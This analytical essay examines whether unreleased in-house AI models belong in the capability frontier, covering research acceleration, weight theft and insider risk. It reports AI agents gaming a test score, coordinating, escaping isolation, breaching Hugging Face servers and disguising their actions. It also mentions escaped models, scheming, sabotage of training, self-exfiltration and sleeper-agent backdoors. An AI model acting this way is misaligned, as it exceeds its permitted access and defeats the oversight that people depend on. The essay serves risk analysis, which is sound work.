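GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 is 15.5 AECI points ahead because OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering. At the older rate of 13.6 points a year, that is more than a year of progress. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but is 12 points behind it, so ranking the two by loss would put the weaker model first.

The effect is just as strong over longer periods. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, have similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's improvement between them came from later stages of training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure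 whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

Anthropic's in-house model from August has a loss of 0.238, almost identical to Fable 5.2's 0.237, but its AECI is 3.6 points lower. A pretrained network about as good as the one in Fable 5.2 therefore existed in August, though finishing the model may have taken some of the following months. Loss can reveal a model's potential early, which is why Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength. It is less useful for measuring what staff can already do with one.

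### OpenAI's lead in months

The estimated lead of OpenAI's unreleased November model, measured in months, depends heavily on which trend in pretraining loss one uses. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The November model's loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about two months of progress at the recent rate and about 16 months at the old one.

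Two months is more plausible because the old rate no longer applied to OpenAI when it trained either model. But that figure measures only a lead in predicting text. OpenAI may have had a little or a lot of post-training left to do on the unreleased model. Anthropic placed OpenAI's public models on its own index but had no capability score for the unreleased one.

The meaning of the steeper line is also disputed. METR found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch index, so the relation between loss and capability seems to have changed. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggests that models differ in how well they use a long output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This could matter because capability tests often let a model write out pages of reasoning, while loss measures one prediction at a time.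 METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

gw offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. gw thinks METR should have presented this as the default explanation. If it is right, the recent rate includes a good deal of catching up and will probably slow down, and the same difference in loss would then represent a longer lead.

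### Who can see unreleased models

A company's staff can compare its in-house models with its products directly, but they usually know little about other companies' in-house models. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's published losses give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but that OpenAI published them because shared safety measures were urgent.

Without such disclosures, outsiders sometimes guess a model's strength from the computing power its developer could have used. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* speculates on this basis that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with about 10^27 arithmetic operations. In December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26, often much less, including models that advanced the frontier. Mythos Preview could be an exception, but these figures show that computing power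 is a poor guide to how capable a company's unreleased models are.

Independent evaluators have had much better access to internal models. In early 2026 METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report and received private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). One METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test its monitoring of AI agents. METR's work was probably the broadest outside look at the existing frontier up to that point, though the public learned its conclusions about risk rather than how far each model was ahead of released products.

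Any such review also goes out of date quickly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That report covered no model stronger than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview by the end of that month. An evaluator who visits once, or who sees each model only just before release, will miss models like this for weeks.

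Embedded evaluators, who have continuing access from within a company, could shorten the delay. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to bring in people from several outside organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company said it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

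Giving outside evaluators access does not necessarily make the numbers public. Anthropic said it redacted METR's October assessment to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, although METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted by Mowshowitz, strongly suspected that the full version contained Anthropic's pretraining losses, though he had no inside knowledge. A month later Kaplan published the losses. So at least some of what companies keep secret about the gap may be less sensitive than they first assume.

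Governments mostly see unreleased models when companies choose to give them access. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested leading companies' models before launch under voluntary agreements. A model that a company never plans to launch can easily fall outside such an agreement.

### Developers that have published nothing comparable

Google had a model in METR's early-2026 exercise but has not published a loss curve like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mowshowitz has called on it to do so. METR's exercise did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, and outsiders can measure how far those models lag behind the best American products, but this doesn't show what the companies use in-house. It is also unclear whether any state has a secret frontier model of its own.

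Because the existing frontier is set by the most capable model anywhere, a disclosure from Google, xAI, a Chinese company or a government could show that it is higher than Anthropic's 186.3, but not that it is lower. Kaplan described the November model as the strongest that Anthropic had deployed internally, so the company might already have had a stronger one in training.

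## Unreleased models that speed up AI research

A company that keeps its strongest model in-house can still use it to build the next one. This is probably the best reason for counting unreleased models as part of the frontier. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Developers use their best models in-house before the public can.
2. Those models do a growing share of AI research.
3. Faster research brings dangerous models sooner and leaves less time to prepare for them.
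4. A model with a hidden flaw can pass it on to its successors before any outsider has examined either model.
5. A promise that covers only released models therefore does nothing during the months when much of the danger builds up.

The history of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's unreleased models supports the first step. Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought it likely that companies would use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems remained in service. They reasoned that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more in-house than on sale.

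### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated AI's part in the work on a scale from no involvement to working entirely alone.

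By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and did none of it entirely alone. The rise is striking even if Claude overrated its own contribution. But Claude's share of the work doesn't show its share of the progress, because the work that people still lead may determine whether a model turns out well.

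Anthropic's coding figures have a similar weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that such counts almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. One reason is that people still have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that this review has become the bottleneck. The general rule is Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work f times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

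1 / ((1 − p) + p/f)

Suppose that writing code took 60% of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as fast. The researcher would finish all their work about 2.1 times as fast. Even if AI wrote code instantly, they would work at most 2.5 times as fast unless AI also sped up the other 40%.

OpenAI has said less about how much of its research AI does, but more about its targets. In October 2025 Sam Altman set a goal of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first goal. It described the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction" (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI did not say how much faster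 its research had become as a result.

### Extra progress from a head start

Suppose an in-house model multiplies a company's research speed by s, and staff use it for L months before the public gets it. In that time the company makes sL months of progress at the old pace, where it would otherwise have made L. The extra progress is

(s − 1) × L months

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview fifteen weeks, or about 3.5 months, before a comparable model went on sale. If Mythos Preview doubled the pace of research, the company gained 3.5 extra months of progress in that time. If it made research 1.3 times as fast, the gain was about one month, and if it made research three times as fast, the gain was seven months.

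This overstates the in-house model's contribution, because without it the staff would have used the best released model. If that model multiplies research speed by s_r, the extra progress from having the unreleased one is (s − s_r) × L. With s at 2 and s_r at 1.7, a 3.5-month head start adds about one month of progress.

Unreleased models can have only a small advantage over released ones, as Anthropic's recurring test of how much each new model can speed up training code shows. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview, still unreleased in April 2026, made it about 52 times as fast. Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, averaged a 51-fold speedup on what appears to be the same test. The advantage may be much larger on other research work, as Model 2's results suggest, so a rule aimed at research acceleration should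 define the frontier by capability at AI research rather than overall capability.

Released models also speed up research, and for many more developers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in METR's tests, public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Across the whole industry, a release might well produce more extra research than months of private use.

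However, the frontier of existing models rises only when somebody passes the leader. A release that helps ten followers work faster may bring them all closer to the leader without making the next record come sooner, unless one of them overtakes the leader or publishes an idea it lacked. Private use speeds up the company already in front. Broadly, an unreleased research model helps the first developer reach a dangerous system sooner, while a released one helps many developers reach one sooner.

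### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the actual acceleration at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study's design. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. METR could date models that Anthropic never released by the day most employees gained access, which put them on the same timeline as the public ones.

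In the main published measurement, AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

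Someone tracking only released models would have seen less of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the usual pace. The newer in-house models make that reading difficult, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They relied partly on the redacted evidence. The estimate covers only tasks with answers that a computer or a person can grade, so it leaves out much of research, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

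METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now used AI to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

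If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then s is about 1.8, and a head start of 3.5 months yields at most 2.8 months of extra progress. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one and AI supplies half of the increase, s is 1.15 and the same head start yields about two weeks. If the pace has tripled and AI again supplies 80% of the increase, it yields 5.6 months. These figures are all upper limits on the unreleased models' contribution, because s here includes the help staff could have had from released models.

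The low estimate of two weeks per model is hardly alarming on its own, and people who doubt that research acceleration should define the frontier can reasonably cite it. But even two weeks could become important if each model makes the next head start more valuable.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubled pace of progress means that AI is helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

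A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose better methods supplied 60% of the original rate of progress and growth in computing power supplied the other 40%. If computing power kept growing as before, the contribution from methods would have to rise from 60% to 160% of the original rate, or about 2.7 times as much, to double the overall rate of progress.

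Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute are equally important:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, labour must increase by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about seven. Cotra gives a range of four to nine. She raises the figure to perhaps ten because, after months of fast progress, the easy improvements have been made and each further one takes more work.

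She notes that staff at Anthropic reported a similar benefit, about 12-fold on average, from the best in-house model. This is weak support, because the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had also found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold benefit very unlikely. It defined this strictly, as the company being indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without them.

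Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a stronger objection. If AI let Anthropic's researchers test many more ideas, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute would cut the increase in labour needed from about seven times to three and a half. Tadepalli uses slightly different weights and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is a separate input. But Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, without the company's figures. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway.

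If Tadepalli is right, AI still helps speed up research, but much of the speed comes from research compute, which has nothing to do with which models a company has trained or released. The analysis supports regulation that limits research compute directly.

### A policy threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic already has a rule about this risk that does not depend on releases. According to Cotra's summary, the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it if overall capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

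In its public risk report in August, the company described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet by a factor of two, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less sure in a private version, quoted by Brinsa, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

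In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already met that threshold.

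She may be right, but METR's ratio is not enough to show it. METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's own pace between March 2024 and October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI made much difference, and measured against a higher starting rate, the same recent progress would be a smaller speedup.

The threshold is useful mainly because it applies regardless of whether Anthropic leads its rivals or anyone outside the company can use its models. A company could cross it with a research model that it never sells, and a rule based only on the released frontier would miss the change. But outsiders depend on the company to notice a crossing, and in this case the conclusion was firmer in the public version of the August report than in the private one.

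### When the gains compound

So far s has stayed the same for each model. If every new model is also better at research than the last, s rises and the next generation arrives sooner.

Suppose each generation of models takes six months of work at the old pace, and the current in-house model doubles that pace. If the speedup s stays at 2, four more generations take 12 months instead of 24. The table shows three ways s could change.

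| Generation | Each model raises s by half | The same, but computing power limits s to 4 | Each model raises s by half, but each generation takes 80% more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Second | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Third | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| All four | 7.2 | 8.0 | 16.1 |

In the first case, each generation takes two-thirds as long as the one before, so the total time stays under nine months no matter how many generations follow. This acceleration can't physically continue forever, but it might stop only after several very fast generations. In the second case, progress speeds up and then settles at four times the old pace, because experiments still need time on a limited supply of chips. In the last case, models keep getting better at research, but the research gets harder faster than they improve, so each generation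 takes longer.

If each model raises research speed by a factor r and the work needed for the next model rises by a factor h, the time per generation is multiplied by h/r. The gains compound as long as r is greater than h.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the same feedback loop into stages. Better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the METR assessment is strong evidence that better models are providing more labour than expected. It is weaker evidence on whether labour can replace computing power. A doubled pace without faster growth in training compute counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour is almost useless without more chips, but it does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power will stop the acceleration at several times today's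 pace. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers could not discover them without bigger training runs.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it was not confident in this finding, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks. Davidson expects progress to become much faster if AI takes over all of AI research, even if the speedup does not compound.

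Stix and colleagues use the term "internal intelligence explosion" for a scenario in which the gains compound inside one company. The company automates its research, the improved models speed up that research further, and whichever company is furthest ahead becomes the most able to extend its lead. This could happen with little sign of it in the company's products, and governments might learn about the new capabilities only after the company had them. A rule could interrupt the process if it were triggered by training or internal deployment, but not if it were triggered by release.

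Nobody knows how likely this is. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. This uncertainty is a reason to track the most capable model that exists, because several generations may pass before fast internal progress shows up in released models.

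### Flaws that pass to the next model

A model that helps build its successor can influence what the successor is like. It may write some of the training examples, grade answers during reinforcement learning, or write the tests used to judge whether the new model is safe. Its influence can be harmful even if it has no bad intention. For instance, a model that tends to exaggerate how much work it has finished might give high marks to other models' exaggerations, and the successor would learn to exaggerate too.

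Stix and colleagues are more worried about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A company might use such a system in its research, or even to replace safety researchers, without knowing that it was scheming. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, AI systems could then, for example, sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of future models. Anthropic itself warns that if models built their own successors, rare faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted by The Decoder).

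These predictions are about systems more autonomous than today's, and companies do check their systems for misbehaviour. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August, and that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in every 47,000 actions. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a person reviews the 50 or so with the highest priority. The low rates could mean that serious misbehaviour is rare, or that the monitors miss it. People read only a tiny part of what the agents do, and subtle damage to a training dataset would be harder to spot than an attempt to delete files.

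Faster research makes this worse, because a company could finish a successor before outsiders have examined the model that helped build it. In the example above, a generation takes six months at the old pace but three months once AI has doubled that pace, which is less than the 15 weeks that the public waited for a model equal to Mythos Preview. With a 15-week wait, the successor comes first whenever s is above about 1.7, which is within the range that METR considers plausible for Anthropic.

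Flaws can also spread through released models, since other developers use them to write code and produce training data. A flaw in a popular public model could reach many more successors than one in a private research model. But independent researchers can test the public model, and users may notice the flaw. Finding a flaw in an unreleased model depends on the developer and any evaluators it has let in. OpenAI, for example, caught GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty itself, yet reportedly planned further research on the same base model.

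## Theft, accidents and concentrated power before release

A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as the company has trained it, even if staff never use it, whereas the model speeds up research only if they do. An unreleased model can also do damage with the access it has inside the company, or give a small group an ability that nobody else has. A restraint condition based on the frontier assumes that the most capable model is the most dangerous, which is only partly true for these risks.

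### Stolen weights

Once a company has trained a model and stored the weights on its servers, a hacker, a spy or an employee could steal a copy. The thief could then run it on other computers, train away its refusals, and use it to attack people or build further models. The developer could not monitor the copy or switch it off.

This is why METR argued in January 2025 that training is harder to reverse than deployment. A company can stop harm that depends on public or in-house use by ending that use, but if it stops training, it still has the weights it has already produced. METR pointed out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work, and thought developers of very powerful AI should do the same.

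The argument is strongest for models that run only on the developer's computers. Publishing the weights is less reversible than training, because it gives everyone the files a thief would otherwise have to steal. A company can delete weights or lock them away. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI encrypted the weights of the main model involved and moved them to restricted storage. Training is therefore reversible until somebody copies the weights, but the risk of theft adds up for as long as the company keeps them. If the chance of theft were 1% a month, the cumulative chance would reach about 11% after a year and 30% after three years, whether or not the model was on sale.

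Security assessments since then have not been very reassuring. In 2024 the think tank RAND published a scale that runs from SL1, enough to deter hobby hackers, to SL5, which should withstand the world's most capable attackers. In August 2025 AI Frontiers reported that Google had aligned its Gemini 2.5 model with SL2. The publication considered SL5 too expensive for any single company, partly because completely isolated networks would slow research down. It also reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, and that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025.

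In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its processes, including its security processes, while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant risks with that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

AI Frontiers argues that a government trying to catch up would have to steal models while they are still internal, because by the time of release it would again be months behind. However, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think outsiders would find an unreleased model's weights no easier to steal than a public model's, and possibly harder. METR adds that secrecy gives some protection, since a thief may not know that the model exists.

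How much a thief gains by stealing a model depends on what they could already use. Suppose the best model available to a thief scores 150. A company has a closely guarded in-house model that scores 160 and has a 1% chance of being stolen. Its public model scores 157 but runs in more data centres and has a 3% chance of being stolen. The thief's expected gain is 0.1 points from the in-house model and 0.21 from the public one, so the public model is the bigger worry. The in-house model becomes the bigger worry if a catastrophic ability, such as designing a new pathogen, appears only at 160.

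Filters make public models more valuable to steal than their public performance suggests. A thief who copied Claude Fable 5's weights, for instance, would leave its classifiers behind and have the full abilities of Claude Mythos 5. For theft, the relevant frontier is the most capable model whose weights someone could realistically steal, and whether that model is on sale matters little.

### Harm from inside the company

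A company's own models and employees already have much of the access that an outside attacker would need. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models may work with training infrastructure, security controls and model weights. For harm to occur, a model or a person must misuse this access, and the company must miss the misuse or react too late.

Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview examined six ways the model itself might cause such harm. Four involve undermining safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training of later models. The other two are self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its weights out of the company and runs on its own, and rogue internal deployment, in which it keeps running on the company's computers without oversight.

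Anthropic estimated separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt was to succeed:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

A more capable model is better at getting past restrictions, which raises the second term. The first term depends more on how the company trained the model. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far, meaning the one that behaved most as the company intended. Anthropic still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because Mythos Preview was much more capable and staff let it work more independently. This supports using the most capable model as a marker of danger, but part of the added risk came from how Anthropic used the model.

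A weaker model with permission to change access controls might be more dangerous than a stronger one without it. Mythos Preview did not have permission to manage access controls at Anthropic, though it had the opportunity to do most of the harmful actions covered in the report.

An employee with a helpful-only model could also be more dangerous than one with a stronger model that refuses harmful requests. Delaney and colleagues suggest measuring the danger from insiders by how much more an internal model helps them than public models do, which amounts to measuring the frontier gap for harmful tasks. They also say that a company's reports can generally focus on "the most capable or highest risk internal model", and those may be different models.

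### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest example of harm before release began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a routine test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

Many of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI did not intend this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from this group. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to communicate with each other, got onto the internet and then entered Hugging Face's systems, which they expected to hold material about the test.

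Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) writes that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

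METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. Many already had the answers they needed but believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

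Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined contained actions that agents had disguised. All the disguises METR found were small experiments, but the ability to disguise actions is worrying in a model whose developer relies on such records to check its behaviour.

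METR's account has weaknesses. The records were so long that the investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading. The copies often made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had been deliberately misleading. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

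### Were the models public?

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been in limited release to a small group of partners. OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July, alongside the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), while the test was running and two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test had fewer safeguards than the public version.

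A restraint condition triggered by release would not have applied to the research model, and one triggered by training might not have stopped it either. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. It later wrote that the two were comparable in scale and that it had trained the research model to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. A model like that might score only slightly higher than the best public model on general capability, or no higher if a competitor's product was stronger.

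Safeguards seem to have made more difference than a small lead in capability would. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company's monitoring of models' reasoning also did not cover the July tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because it improved the monitoring with hindsight, but the difference between the protected and unprotected versions is still very large.

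People disagree about how much the incident shows about AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, sees it mainly as a failure of security operations, because OpenAI isolated the agents from each other but let them all reach a shared service with network access. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted by Booth, asks what to expect from much more powerful models if a company can't contain this one. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

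Horatau is right that better security engineering could probably have prevented this attack. But the agents got out by finding previously unknown flaws, and a stronger model would presumably find more. The incident is good evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because most of what the agents did served the narrow aim of getting a better test score.

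The Hugging Face break-in was not an isolated case, though OpenAI considers it the most severe of its kind that it has found from its own models. Booth reports that OpenAI had shut down another in-house model after it escaped its test environment. An Anthropic researcher who was out at lunch discovered that Mythos had gained unauthorised access when the model sent an email. METR had documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

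### Is in-house use easier to stop?

People who define the frontier by released models can reply that in-house use is smaller in scale and easier to stop. A company knows its employees and controls the computers, while a public model may have millions of users, including criminals. OpenAI's response partly supports this. It began stopping the tests soon after an alert on 19 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked the weights. Withdrawing a popular product would have disrupted far more people.

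A model with few users can still run at large scale. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, but they could start thousands of agents at once. In-house agents may also have access that a company would never give a customer. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test that day, a second unreleased model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. An outside thief with similar access would have had a good start towards stealing valuable research.

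A company also has to notice a problem before it can stop it. One of OpenAI's teams saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised that it could continue. OpenAI did not detect the July activity until eight days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and by then Hugging Face had already cut them off and announced the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. After the shutdown, OpenAI found another version of the model still running and stopped it on 29 July.

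Keeping a model in-house prevents most people from misusing it, which is a large advantage if the model could help many of them build weapons. It does less to prevent accidents when a few employees can run thousands of copies, particularly if those copies lack the monitoring and filters that protect the public version.

### Abilities that nobody else knows about

A small group could also use an unreleased model to gain power. If a company's in-house model could break into almost any computer system, and only a few executives decided who used it, they could spy on competitors, put pressure on officials or offer the ability to a government in exchange for protection. Other people would be slow to defend themselves because they would not know the ability existed. If the group then used what it gained to secure more money, computing power and influence, democratic institutions might eventually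 be unable to check it.

Concentrated power is the most speculative of these dangers, because the case for it rests on arguments about future models rather than on incidents. In a January 2025 essay, METR makes a modest version of the argument, that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI. METR also illustrates how secrecy adds to the harm. If people know that AI can produce photorealistic images of any scene, they can be suitably suspicious of pictures, but if only a few people know, they can deceive everyone else more easily.

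Telling people about an ability removes some of this advantage without giving everyone the ability. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, governments and software companies learned what it could do, and partners could begin fixing flaws. AI Frontiers calls the time before public release, when defenders can prepare, an "adaptation buffer". Public release is a more drastic way to reduce the advantage, and it has its own risks.

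The risk of concentrated power depends more on the size and secrecy of a company's lead than on how capable its best model is. Even a very strong model gives a company less of an advantage if three competitors have equally strong ones. The number of copies matters too, since a company may be able to do more with a million copies of its second-best model than with a thousand copies of its best.

A released model could also be used to gain power. In 2024 researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well in safety tests but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. An insider could similarly try to give a model a hidden loyalty before release. If the model then became widely used, the insider could have influence wherever people relied on it.

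## Misuse and imitation after release

Most people who would use AI to do serious harm do not work at an AI company and could not steal a model's weights, so they can use only models that are sold or free to download. This is the main argument for defining the frontier by released models.

### How a weaker model can do more harm

The number of attacks to expect from a model depends on who can use it as well as on how capable it is:

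expected extra attacks = N × a × u

N is the number of people who would try to misuse the model if they could use it. The chance that one of them gets past its safeguards is a, and u is how much the model raises their chance of success, compared with the tools they already have. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Model | N | a | u | Expected extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest, used only in-house | 1 | 50% | 20 percentage points | 0.1 |
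| Weaker, on public sale with filters | 100 | 10% | 5 percentage points | 0.5 |
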